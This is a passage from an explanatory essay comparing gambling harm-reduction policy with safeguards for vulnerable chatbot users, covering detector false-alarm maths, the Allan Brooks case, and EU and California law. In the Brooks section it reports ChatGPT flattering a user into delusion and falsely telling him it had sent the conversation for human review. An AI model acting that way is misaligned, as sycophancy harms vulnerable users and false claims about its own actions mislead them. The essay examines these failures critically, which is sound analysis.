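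People could have moved to other kinds of gambling, but most apparently didn't. Engebø and colleagues estimate that the share of Norwegians playing slot machines fell from 18.7% in 2005–2007 to 1.5% in 2008–2013, while the share using foreign gambling websites rose only from 3.6% to 4.2%. (Engebø works for the Norwegian regulator, and most people contacted for these surveys didn't take part.)

Measures that apply to everyone can also fail. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes a study in which limiting machines to notes of $20 or less made no difference to how people gambled. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling* reports that revenue went up when South Australia cut the number of machines allowed in each venue. Using smaller notes or walking to the next machine may not interrupt gambling the way having to find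 coins does.

### Blaming the customer or burdening everyone

Critics of targeted protection say that talk of a "small minority" excuses the company by implying that if only a few people get hurt, they must be at fault. Kesaite and colleagues say that the gambling industry often argues that individuals should gamble responsibly, which shifts responsibility from the companies to their customers.

The criticism is fair, but it applies to a bad inference rather than to the statistics. A product can cause harm even when a small minority suffers most of it. Few people have a peanut allergy, but we still expect food companies to label peanuts on every packet. OpenAI reasoned better when it said that ChatGPT can feel unusually personal, "especially for vulnerable individuals", and that this raises the stakes (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*).

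The usual objection to general limits is that they burden people who were never going to be harmed, and for some measures this is a serious objection. Someone who can easily afford to lose £3,000 a month at poker has a reasonable complaint about a limit of £1,000. But targeted measures impose burdens too. Britain's checks apply only to high spenders, and the industry still attacked them. *Data inconsistences and ‘self-harm on an immense scale’* (Evans, 2026) takes the quoted phrase in its title from one critic. The gambling minister, Baroness Twycross, told the Gambling Commission that the checks should protect people in financial difficulty without creating "unnecessary burdens".

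The burden of changing a product for everyone depends on what users give up. Most would lose very little if a chatbot flattered them less, and some would prefer it. But a strict limit on chatting could deprive a housebound person of company they value. So it makes sense to start with general changes that remove only what few people would miss.

### The trouble with screening for a rare problem

A chatbot company has an advantage over a casino, because people often tell a chatbot what is wrong. But as we saw with psychosis, false alarms can outnumber real cases when a problem is rare. Suppose 0.15% of users are suicidal in a given week, in line with OpenAI's estimate. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Per million users, it would do this:

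| | Suicidal | Not suicidal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users are suicidal, so about 12% of flags are correct. With a billion users, the detector would flag about 11 million people a week. If a human reviewer spent five minutes on each, the company would need around 24,000 full-time reviewers, and the detector would still miss 150,000 suicidal people.

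Whether 12% is good enough depends on the response to a flag, since there are about seven false alarms for every correct one. Showing a helpline number to seven people who don't need it is worth it to reach one who does. But sending the police to eight homes when only one person is suicidal would be terrible, and people who heard about it might stop confiding in the chatbot.

Reducing false alarms matters more than catching the last few cases. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of users who aren't suicidal, rather than 1%, then 57% of the people it flagged would be suicidal. A second check could also help. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, 92% of the people flagged by both would be suicidal, but only 81% of suicidal users would be flagged by both. Their mistakes would probably overlap, though, since a novelist writing a suicide scene might trigger both.

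Tests of new detectors need to be large enough to measure such low error rates. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested an AI model that looks for signs of one-sided attachment in conversations. The model judges each conversation five times, and the operator chooses how many of those judgements must agree before it flags the conversation. This is a sensible way to balance missed cases against false alarms. But the test used only 30 invented dialogues. Even if all 30 had been harmless and the model had flagged none, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10%.

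### Allan Brooks

Screening people beforehand wouldn't have identified Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. Nolan reports that the conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours, and that Brooks was delusional for around three weeks. If all 300 hours fell within those weeks, he averaged about 14 hours of chatting a day. Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him recover from the delusion.

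Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, got permission to study the transcripts. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks when Adler ran them after the episode. OpenAI had developed these tools with the MIT Media Lab and released them in March, two months before the episode, without committing to use them. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, the tools rated more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in a sample of 200 messages as showing "unwavering agreement". Futurism adds that more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique.

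Adler told Nolan that the warning signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

Adler's percentages would be more informative with a comparison, because the results don't show how often the tools flag harmless conversations. A chatbot that agrees with someone about a pasta recipe might also score high for agreement. But the tools were used to assess the chatbot, not to diagnose the user. If they also flagged constant agreement in ordinary conversations, OpenAI would have a reason to change the product for everyone rather than ignore the tools.

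After the episode, Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team to report severe psychological harm, and a reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. ChatGPT also falsely told him it had sent the conversation for human review. People who say a product has harmed them are the easiest vulnerable users to find, so a company should at least read their messages properly before it builds more sophisticated protections.

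### Which chatbot safeguards work?

Evidence on chatbot safeguards mostly concerns the quality of replies rather than the effects on users. OpenAI directs people in distress to crisis lines and moves sensitive conversations to safer models. In difficult mental-health conversations, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from its updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which shows how hard it is to define a good reply. OpenAI's announcement doesn't report how many people called a crisis line or whether they were safer afterwards.

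Age checks target a trait that is much easier to define than vulnerability. Research on gambling gives them some support. *Gambling among 16-year-olds and associated covariates* suggests that Finland's minimum age of 18 reduced problem gambling among young people. But neither age checks nor parental controls protect an adult like Brooks. Parental controls also help only if a parent sets them up, and the loneliest teenagers may not have a parent who does. No published trials seem to show that either measure reduces harm from chatbots.

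Making a chatbot less flattering would protect people whom no check identifies as vulnerable. This is possible, since 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports a test in which Grok and Gemini encouraged a simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer version of ChatGPT were more restrained. Companies can also test for flattery before they release a model. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that OpenAI had no such test before it released its sycophantic update in April 2025.

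We don't have a trial showing that less flattery prevents delusions. But reducing flattery takes little effort and the mechanism is plausible, so waiting for proof would be a mistake. The main risk is reducing it too far, since a chatbot that argues with everything would be unpleasant and might drive distressed people to a worse chatbot.

Limits on long sessions have a similar rationale, because problems can build up over many messages. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long chats. It now says its latest models behave reliably more than 95% of the time in a difficult test of long conversations. It has also added gentle reminders to take a break, but hasn't published evidence that they change what people do. A reminder that users can dismiss with one tap might turn out like the $20 limit on banknotes. Adler recommends nudging people to start a new chat instead of continuing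 an old one.

A firm limit would probably do more. If Brooks really was chatting for 14 hours a day, a four-hour daily cap would have interrupted his spiral on most days. It would hardly have affected participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial, where even the heaviest users averaged less than half an hour a day. Like a limit on gambling losses, a cap would apply to everyone but affect only the heaviest users. It would still need exceptions for people who use chatbots at work all day, and determined users could switch to another company's chatbot. Nobody has tested such a cap, so a company should try it on a small scale and ask the people affected how they are doing.

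### Whom does the law count as vulnerable?

The European Union's AI Act uses both strategies. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, even without deceiving them. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. They apply even if the company didn't intend the harm.

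California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take steps to keep the chatbot from showing them sexually explicit images. California has since added the law named after Adam Raine.

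| Law | Whom it treats as vulnerable | Protection for other people |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative techniques | Nobody in particular | The ban protects everyone |
| EU ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | People at risk because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation | None |
| California's SB 243 | Known minors and people who express suicidal thoughts | A notice that the chatbot is AI, if they might reasonably think it's human |

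The EU's list leaves out some of the people who seem most at risk from companion chatbots. The European Commission's guidelines say that loneliness doesn't count as a social or economic situation because anyone can experience it, though the ban on manipulative techniques may still protect lonely people. Disability includes long-term mental impairments, so it would presumably cover someone with schizophrenia but might not cover someone having a first psychotic episode. Most of the Vanderbilt patients whom chatbots had made worse were having a first episode.

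From July 2027, companies in California must also report how many times they referred users to crisis services. The number will be hard to interpret. A company could report more referrals because its users are in worse trouble, or because its detector catches more real cases or raises more false alarms.

Neither approach to vulnerability would have helped Brooks much. He was an adult without a known disability, so in Europe he would have had to rely on the general ban and show that ChatGPT had used manipulative or deceptive techniques. He already knew he was talking to an AI, and unless he had mentioned suicide, California law would have entitled him at most to a notice telling him so.
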